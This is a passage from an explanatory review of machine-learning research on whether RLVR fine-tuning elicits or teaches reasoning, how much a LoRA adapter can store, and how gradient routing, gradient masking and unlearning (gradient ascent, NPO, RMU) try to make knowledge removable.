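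No one can add up p(x)^α over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard statistical method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the new version *x′* in place of *x* with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]},

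where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing *x′* when the current text is *x*. It does this ten times before the model adds another block. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an answer is right. On typical mathematics problems, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for RLVR. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the RLVR training data, power sampling scored 57.3% and the RLVR model 53.7%. Power sampling uses no other model and no training data, so these results are direct evidence that the base model can reach much of this performance on its own.

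However, the comparison with ordinary sampling overstates the method's benefit. Lowering the temperature alone raised the same model's MATH500 score to 69.0%, two thirds of the way to its score with RLVR. The method's largest lead over RLVR, 59.8 points on HumanEval, came from an instruction-tuned Phi model whose score RLVR had lowered from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with newer models and harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR and no SFT, and allowed 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH500, power sampling closed only 18% of the gap between the base and trained models, and 19% and 27% for two other pairs of base and trained models. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues already sampled the base model at a fairly low temperature. But the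 share is still 61% in Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when measured from low-temperature sampling. The choice of models and the strength of the RLVR training probably account for much of the remaining difference.

Power sampling gave no consistent benefit on AIME problems. The scores are percentages, and the second row shows a single run in which the base model always output its most probable token.

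| Method | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| Most probable token | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Power sampling | 9.6 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 20.4 |
| RLVR-trained model | 23.1 | 22.9 | 26.7 | 26.3 |

This failure is stronger evidence about the sampler than about the base model. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is highly probable, so a method that searches for probable text may get stuck in it. Longer answers also require more rewriting to approximate the method's target. The base model might still have the ability, but power sampling stops bringing it out on hard problems.

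### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues then asked how many of the trained model's decisions the base model needs. In their token-replacement experiment, both models read the text so far and predict the next token. The base model samples that token as usual unless the two models disagree on which token is most probable. When they disagree, the program inserts the trained model's choice, and the base model continues from there.

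On 120 problems from four years of AIME, the base model solved 10.0% per attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. When the program replaced only about 4% of the tokens, the base model solved 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain (confidence interval 77% to 109%).

The percentage is small partly because text is predictable. Lin and colleagues had found that a base model's top choice matched its chat version's in 78% of positions, and many of those tokens only complete a word or a formula. But 4% is much more help than the percentage suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model intervened about 250 times in each one. Just specifying which positions to change can take up to 1,500 bits, while 10 bits are enough to state the answer to an AIME problem. Still, the trained model doesn't seem to be passing on answers, since it gets most of the problems wrong itself.

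The trained model always opens with "Alright", a replacement that is easy to copy. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and then continue on its own, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RLVR. The exact share is doubtful, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

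The later choices are harder to imitate. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved openings or words of reflection such as "Wait". But the trained model uses "Wait" nearly six times per answer and the base model hardly ever does, so they tried inserting it by rule. Adding the word where there is no mistake to find does not help the base model. Inserting it whenever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula lowered the score to 4.5%, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening lowered the score to 0.3%.

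Another test kept the "Alright" opening and the same rule for disagreements, but inserted the base model's most probable token instead of the trained model's. This scored 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's token. The trained model therefore contributes the right token as well as the right place to intervene.

Token replacement also complicates the argument from pass@k. At k = 256, the base and trained models solved nearly the same share of the AIME problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, while the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model falls just short of that. Pass@256 can evidently understate the value of a trained model's choices, because the model's answers have also become less varied. However, the combined result cannot show that either model could solve the extra problems alone.

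### Steering the base model at the right moments

Replacing tokens puts the trained model's words into the answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead had the base model generate the words and used the trained model to determine when to steer the base model.

They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort sentences from the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, each a type of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a direction to add to the base model's activations to make that model more likely to choose the trained model's next token. When the combined system solves a problem, both models predict each token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the category from the trained model's activations, and the system adds the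 matching vector to the base model's activations.

Averaged over three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by RLVR, but only 11% for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows MATH500 results as percentages and omits the smallest RLVR pair and one distilled pair.

| Base model | Training | Base | Steered | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
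| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation-style SFT, then RLVR | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

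Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They argue that the trained models of each size perform about equally well, so the difference must lie in what the steering vectors can bring out. But at 1.5 billion weights, the distilled model scored 93.4% and the RLVR model 58.6%. The fairest comparison is at 32 billion, where both trained models started from the same base and reached nearly the same score. There, steering closed 60% of the gap between the base and the RLVR model, but only 15% of the gap between the base and the distilled model, which still supports their conclusion.

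Recovery, which averaged 76%, also declined with model size. On the two harder tests, steering closed about 93% of the gap for the two smaller RLVR models, but only about 52% for those with 7 and 32 billion weights. Larger models may learn something from RLVR that a dozen fixed directions can't reproduce. Low recovery is ambiguous for both these models and distilled ones, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might recover more.

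Control experiments show that the method depends on the right directions. The base models did worse with random vectors in place of the trained ones than with no steering. With the right vectors in randomly chosen categories, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions instead of points of disagreement made the 1.5-billion-weight model slightly worse and recovered 28% of the gap for the 32-billion-weight model.

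Venhoff and colleagues also point to two 2025 studies by Ward and colleagues. One found directions in base models that steer reasoning, and the other recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 LoRA adapters. Like the 13 parameters of TinyLoRA, those adapters show that a small change can be enough. These results don't show that the base model could produce the change by itself. Venhoff's experiment uses the trained model to help fit the vectors, and then to select the category and the moment for every problem. An operator who has lost the trained model has lost that guidance, although the vectors could survive in a small file.

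### Finishing, reliability and reach

Evaluators normally limit the number of tokens in an answer and count an unfinished answer as wrong, so a model can score higher just by learning to finish within the limit, without reasoning any better. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from the others in 20 published RLVR models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. All the starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, mostly by distillation, so they had more training than the pretrained models in most of the experiments above.

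A model's accuracy is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. Yang divides a change in accuracy accordingly:

finishing = (change in share finished) × (trained model's accuracy when finished)

reliability = (starting model's share finished) × (change in accuracy when finished)

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points (0.3 × 0.6) come from finishing more answers and 6 points (0.6 × 0.1) come from being more reliable on the answers it finishes.

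Yang separates out a third part, reach, using problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Reach is the trained model's score on these problems minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times. The subtraction matters because eight attempts can easily miss a solution. With 24 more attempts each, the trained models solved 23% of the problems that the starting models had got wrong eight times, and the starting models solved 27% of those that the trained models had got wrong eight times.

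With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Many of the starting models only needed more tokens. On one group of problems where RLVR had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with a limit that their starting models rarely hit. At that limit, they gained an average of 3.2 points on physics problems from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Gains from reach averaged only 0.3 points across all 20 models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

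Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in the original eight attempts. With more attempts, the starting model solved most of them too, and in other cases the two models' answers differed only in form. In five cases, the trained model had done physics that the starting model had failed to do. In a separate comparison of successful and failed derivations, an AI system identified 26 steps that had determined the outcome, and all of them also appeared somewhere in the starting model's samples. The starting model had often written the right step but failed to complete the derivation.

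The strict definition of reach keeps the figure low. A problem doesn't count if the starting model failed seven times and ran out of tokens once. On physics, problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished supplied about a tenth of the gain for models with ample token limits and a third for those with tight ones. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the unfinished problems that the RLVR-trained models had solved. If Yang had counted such problems as unsolved, reach would have risen to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, which was trained for an unusually long 3,000 steps. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five confirmed physics successes.

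Yang found somewhat more reach, between 0.9 and 1.3 points on physics, in four of the five models with at least 7 billion weights. For the 32-billion-weight model, a judge more lenient about answer formats lowered the figure from 1.3 points to 0.4. Whether reach grows with scale is still unclear.

### Evidence for new abilities

In RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by helping the model to its first success. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, several of which had already had instruction or reasoning training.

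Their method has three steps, which they repeat three times. First they give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how soon it finds a solution. Then they pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve at all, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20. Finally they run ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. The approach draws on controlled experiments by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, who emphasised training on problems that are hard for a model but within its reach.

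Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of half a point on three mathematics tests, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, the starting models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these. Since 350 cases were unsolved after training, the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

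This is the largest reported expansion here, but RLVR may not be the cause. The teacher's solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so they can't separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the later RLVR. Yang similarly trained an 8-billion-weight model on physics with hints or a teacher's derivations. None of the four kinds of help that Yang could evaluate clearly improved on plain RLVR on new problems, though the runs were short, with at most 60 updates.

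The starting scores are also questionable. One of the five models, distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt and 78% within 256. An older distilled model of the same size scored 94% with a single attempt in Venhoff's experiment. A short token limit that cut off most of the answers could explain the low score. Some of the newly solved problems would then reflect finishing, in Yang's terms, rather than new reasoning. The counts also don't quite match the published percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86.

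RLVR has a different opportunity with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine. An agent may need the result of one search to know what to search for next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. A model that can search only once per attempt won't find the answer, however many attempts it gets. The paper therefore measures pass@(k, T), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with up to *T* rounds of interaction in each.

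Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, was trained by RLVR on 200 questions that require searching. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the starting model solved 77 of 100 new questions in which one search has to build on another. The RLVR-trained model solved 81, including five that the starting model had missed, but it failed one that the starting model had solved. A model trained by SFT on worked examples of the same 200 questions solved 73.

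Zhai and colleagues present this as a genuine expansion of the model's abilities. Their definition requires a problem that the starting model can't solve in any number of attempts, which 64 attempts can't establish. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more often than not. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the trained model gained three and lost three by chance alone.

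The case is somewhat stronger when the results include questions that need two independent searches. Across both types, the trained model solved ten questions that the starting model missed and missed two that the starting model solved. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The contrast with SFT is clearer, because on the questions with dependent searches, the RLVR model solved nine that the SFT model missed and missed only one that the SFT model solved. This shows that learning from its own attempts suited the model better than imitating examples. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift towards strategies the starting model already used, mainly in how it combines the information it finds. Even if RLVR extended what the agent can do, it seems to have done so by making existing steps reliable enough to chain together.

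That possibility challenges the simple division between eliciting and teaching. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but 256 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly all have failed.

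### What the base model can do unaided

Token replacement and steering both run the trained model throughout, so neither shows what an operator could do with the base model alone. Measuring pass@k requires only the base model and a person or program that can recognise a right answer.

A base model given a few attempts can come close to or exceed its trained version's score on a single attempt. On the 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 20.8% within four attempts, slightly more than the 19.8% that the trained model solved in one. The trained model's answers are longer, but four answers from the base model still take about 13,000 tokens, twice as many as one from the trained model. In the 8-billion-weight pair, the base model solved 27.3% within four attempts, and the trained model solved 28.3% in one.

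If no one can check the answers, the operator can sample several and choose the most common one. With 16 base-model answers per problem, Zhang and colleagues got 20 of the 120 problems right this way, or 16.7%. That closes about 70% of the gap between the base model's single-attempt accuracy and the trained model's, without any training or access to the trained model. It takes eight times as many tokens as a single answer from the trained model. Voting also raises the trained model's accuracy, to 25.8%, so the trained model is still ahead when voting is used for both.

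These figures come from a model with 4 billion weights and a small number of problems. The other studies extend to 32 billion weights at most, and few of the training runs were as long as ProRL v2's. Within that range, the base model could achieve most of RLVR's gain in mathematical accuracy with more sampling. An adapter trained this way would mainly save its operator that extra sampling, and detaching it would make the extra sampling necessary again. The same can't be assumed for an adapter trained by distillation, or for long tasks in which the base model's success rate is too low for repeated attempts to help.

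## Fine-tuning that adds knowledge the base model lacks

A base model that usually fails a competition problem may solve it once in fifty attempts. Repeated attempts don't help with a fact that wasn't in its training data, such as one employee's eight-digit staff number. The model would almost never produce the number by chance, and nobody could tell it was right without another record of it. Changing which circuits the model uses doesn't help either, because the number isn't in the weights, so an adapter that makes the model give the right number has to contain it.

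### How a model takes in new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when SFT includes facts the base model doesn't know. To identify these facts, they asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question. With each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36% of the questions) and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with every prompt (24%). The rest fell in between.

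The fine-tuning results suggest that most of the unknown facts were missing from the model, although a run of 170 wrong answers doesn't by itself prove that a fact is absent. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five sets of facts and tested it on questions outside those sets. The fine-tuned models correctly answered only 0.4% to 3.2% of the unknown test questions. If the model had already contained many of these facts, fine-tuning on similar questions should have helped it answer more of them.

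In the main experiment, the training set always had the same size but a varying share of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A straight-line formula describes the effect well:

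accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. Suppose half the set is known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4%.

When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues treat such errors as hallucinations, since the model gives false answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts.

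*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one likely cause of hallucinations after fine-tuning on new facts. Earlier research had found that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the names it learned as answers, even in unrelated contexts where they don't belong.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire facts mainly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them to use the knowledge they already have. This holds for the early passes over the training data, but their model eventually learned every unknown fact in its training set. Llama-3-8B also learned some recent news in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment.

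### How many facts an adapter can hold

To measure how much an adapter can store, researchers need training data that the base model can't already predict. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704, and knowledge of language can't reduce that number. If a model with a trained adapter can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter has stored the other 604. The researchers trained on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

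On a small model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight, while a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 bits per parameter and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. Rank-1 adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. Adapters in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored more than adapters in the attention layers. In the smaller Qwen model, they stored more than four times as much as attention adapters of about the same size.

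An adapter needs a network to work through when it stores arbitrary content, but surprisingly, that network doesn't have to be pretrained. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random network's output was too weak to make any token likely, so they added a single trainable number to scale it up. The adapter then stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained model with the same scaling. Random weights were far less useful for elicitation, where Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get no more than 1.1% on GSM8K.

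A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues calculate that, at 2 bits per parameter, it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. An eight-digit staff number takes about 26.4 bits, so the adapter could hold roughly 3 million of them.

Ordinary fine-tuning would store far fewer. Storing 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter in the Qwen models took at least 160 passes over each random sequence, and almost 1,300 in the longest run. In a separate experiment with three passes through the data, an adapter stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits of a number that appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The estimate also leaves out whatever an adapter needs to recognise a reworded question.

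*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports a limit of this kind with more realistic material. At a fixed rank, performance fell as the number of stored items grew, and it fell sooner at lower ranks. Low-rank adapters used their parameters more efficiently in these tests, so the study suggests dividing knowledge among many small adapters. Tan and colleagues instead found that adapters stored more bits per parameter at higher ranks. They trained for much longer on random data, which may explain the difference. Dividing the knowledge would also let an operator detach one group of facts and keep the others.

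Capacity also limits ordinary SFT. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared ranks from 1 to 512 on instruction and reasoning data. High-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. The capacity limits in *Bits That Count* predict when this will happen. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text carries about 1 bit per token for a language model. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it would be full after memorising about 6 million tokens. Learning a general skill from the same text should take much less capacity.

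In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025), Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues trained on up to 20 billion tokens of programming and mathematics. Memorising that much text at these rates would take 10 billion parameters, more than many base models have. A developer who wants to add a whole field of knowledge may therefore need full fine-tuning, which leaves no adapter to detach.

### What new facts cost

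An adapter can damage other abilities long before it is full. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught up to 3,000 facts to the already instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and used only questions that the model had always got wrong. Their rank-1 adapters covered three MLP matrices in each layer, for a total of about 1.8 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, such an adapter could store about 3.5 million bits. Even at a generous 100 bits per answer, 3,000 facts would use less than a tenth of that capacity.

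The table shows the share of new facts that the model recalled and its scores on two general tests, all in percent. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that many people get wrong.

| New facts | Recalled | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 68.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 66.0 | 30.6 |
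| 100 | 98 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 57.9 | 29.4 |

Training on ten facts lowered the MMLU score more than training on 500. With so few examples, the model seems to have learned to repeat their answers. When the researchers asked it 21,036 questions ten times each, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. The original model's most frequent answer came up 661 times.

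The harm per added fact therefore varies, and it probably depends on the training recipe. Pletenev and colleagues trained every adapter for ten passes at the same learning rate. When they added one familiar fact for each of the 3,000 new ones, the MMLU score rose from 57.9% to 62.3%, but recall fell to 92%. With ten familiar facts for each new one, recall fell to 48%, though more training might have raised it.

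Detaching the adapter undoes the harm along with the learning. MMLU goes back to 67.7%, and the model no longer knows the 3,000 facts.

### Training knowledge into a removable part

An adapter isolates only what a model learns after pretraining. If the base model learned about virology in pretraining, it keeps that knowledge when a virology adapter is detached. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes a way to separate chosen knowledge during pretraining so that a developer can delete it afterwards.

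In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. Gradient routing limits which weights it can change. Let *a* be the output of one part of the network. The method replaces it with

x = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where *m* is a mask and stop(a) has the same value as *a* but counts as a constant when the optimiser works out how to change the weights. The two terms add up to *a*, so the model's prediction is the same as before. But the learning signal that passes back through this point is multiplied by *m*. If *m* is 0, the weights behind it learn nothing from the example by this route.

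Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to some layers, routed the learning from chosen text to them during training, and then deleted those neurons. A little more training on ordinary text repaired the damage that the deletion did to the model's general performance.

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a 28-million-weight model that writes children's stories, trying to remove stories about forests and trees. They compared it with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an ordinary unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted text. To see how well the removal lasted, they retrained each model on 64 forest stories. When every forest story in the training data was labeled, gradient routing's removal lasted no better than RMU's, after accounting for the general harm gradient routing did to the model. Leaving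 the forest stories out of pretraining worked best.

When some of the labels were missing, gradient routing did better than leaving out the labelled stories, because a model trained on the filtered data still learns from every forest story the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues attribute gradient routing's advantage to absorption, in which the removable neurons, once they can predict forest stories, also help predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves fewer errors for the rest of the network to learn from.

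The same researchers then routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion weights. At first, deleting that part raised the loss on general text (by 1.94) even more than on biology texts (by 1.69). After a short repair on general text and retraining on two biology documents, the deletion had a small but specific effect, with the loss still 0.18 higher on biology texts and 0.03 higher on general text. An increase of 0.18 means that the model gives each correct token about 17% less probability on average.

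### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed where the mask applies. Blocking the signal at a layer's output disturbs learning in every earlier layer and still lets the unwanted text update some weights meant to stay clean. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes the changes for all weights as usual and then cancels those outside the removable part. They tested it by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

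| Training text | Network used for prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All of it | Removable part only |
| Labelled general text | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled text | All of it | All |

The training described in the second row prepares the rest of the network to work without the removable part. After training, the developer sets that part's weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues compare the first row's procedure to training a LoRA adapter.

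They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained normally. This took 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens. A model from which RMU had removed biology needed only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. Models trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, or 350 if medicine, chemistry and environmental science were also left out.

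Wikipedia's biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovering the deleted knowledge therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training had contained, compared with a tenth after RMU. Most of the knowledge must have gone with the deleted weights, but some of it came back easily. The masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than that of a filtered model that was equally good on general text.

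Leakage through unlabelled text was also low. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million weights, though this is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

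Strict separation makes the removable part a poor store of knowledge. Before the deletion, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as a normal model trained with 15% of the computation. Looser masking raised that figure to 70%, but it also raised the knowledge left after the deletion from the equivalent of 1% of normal training to 12%. A developer who wants a useful biology module for trusted users therefore has to accept that more biology knowledge will remain when the module is removed.

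Applying the same rule to an existing model is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested this with REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. As *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes it, REX copies some experts to make removable ones, weakens the originals, and trains the router to send hazardous topics to the copies. The developer then removes the copies from the public model and keeps them. With gradient masking alone, a measure of the biology knowledge left in the retained weights was 68.4%. The full method lowered it only to 64.3%. Masking keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already hold. A frozen base model with an adapter has the same limitation.

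*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), by other researchers, reports routing updates into adapters on frozen pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in SFT. The largest model in earlier tests had 5 billion weights.

### Updates that store and elicit

Many adapters probably both add knowledge and unlock capabilities the base model already has. A company might train one on its product catalogue and on examples of good customer service, which the base model could already imitate. Distillation may also mix new content with reasoning steps the student model already had.

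Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, analysed a mixed case simple enough to solve exactly. A single attention layer has to learn a table of relationships of the form

S + wwᵀ,

where *S* is a large matrix that both tasks share and *w* is a single list of numbers that only the new task uses. Pretraining estimates *S* from plentiful data, and a rank-1 adapter then learns *w* from far fewer examples. The adapter is too small to correct the errors in the estimate of *S*, and these act as noise while it learns *w*. A better base model thus makes new content easier to learn, even though it doesn't contain that content.

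The analysis also shows that when fine-tuning reuses the pretraining inputs, the model's test error alone doesn't reliably indicate how accurately the adapter's *w* captures the new part.

In real models it is harder to tell added knowledge from knowledge the model already had. After Pletenev and colleagues taught the Llama model ten facts, it always gave the right answer to 111 questions that it had never got right before, at most ten of which were in the training set. The original model had refused to answer about a fifth of the 111. For instance, when asked for the home arena of the Anaheim Storm, a model may first reply that it can't find any information and after training say "Anaheim Arena". It may have known this all along or guessed from the team's name.

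In about a quarter of the 111 cases, the model gave one of its overused answers, which happened to be right. It also completely lost 409 answers that it had always given correctly. Counting newly correct answers therefore overstates how much knowledge an adapter has added, since some come from a greater willingness to answer and some from luck.

Tan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate storing facts from learning a skill. They trained two adapters for a small instruction-tuned Qwen model on questions about staff records, one with SFT and the other with GRPO, a common form of RLVR. Most prompts included the record, so the model only had to read off the answer. A few asked for a secret code that appeared only in the training answer.

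Both adapters scored 100% on new questions whose answers were in the prompt. The SFT adapter also stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit codes, while the GRPO adapter stored none. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were right. The model never sampled a correct eight-digit code, so it never received a reward for one.

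Reinforcement learning can also store some of its training data. On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, SFT and GRPO both reached about 94%. The SFT adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57. GRPO can reinforce a particular answer if the model already produces it often.

An operator who tested the two staff-record adapters only on ordinary questions would find no difference between them. If both were detached, the base model might relearn to read the records from either kind of training, but someone who still had the secret codes would have to supply them again.

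## Relearning after a capability has been removed

A lower score after an operator detaches an adapter doesn't, on its own, show whether the base model still has the ability. Developers face the same problem with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as personal data, copyrighted text or hazardous science, without the expense of pretraining a new model. A model that stops giving an answer may no longer contain it, or may contain it but fail to produce it. To find out which, researchers fine-tune the model briefly and test whether it gives the answer again.

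### How unlearning methods work

An unlearning run uses two sets of data. The forget set contains what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains material the model should go on handling well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It minimises the average of

log π(x),

where π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*. This loss has no lowest value, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so a long run can ruin the whole model. A common variant, gradient difference, adds the usual training loss on the retain set to limit the damage.

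Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as the average of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(x) / π₀(x))),

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first, NPO pushes a text's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. If β is 0.1, the push has dropped to 18% of that strength by the time the text is ten billion times less likely. For a text of 50 tokens, that takes a cut of only 37% in the probability of each token.

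RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations, minimises ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set, where *h* is the model's activations at a chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a constant that sets how far RMU pushes the activations in that direction.

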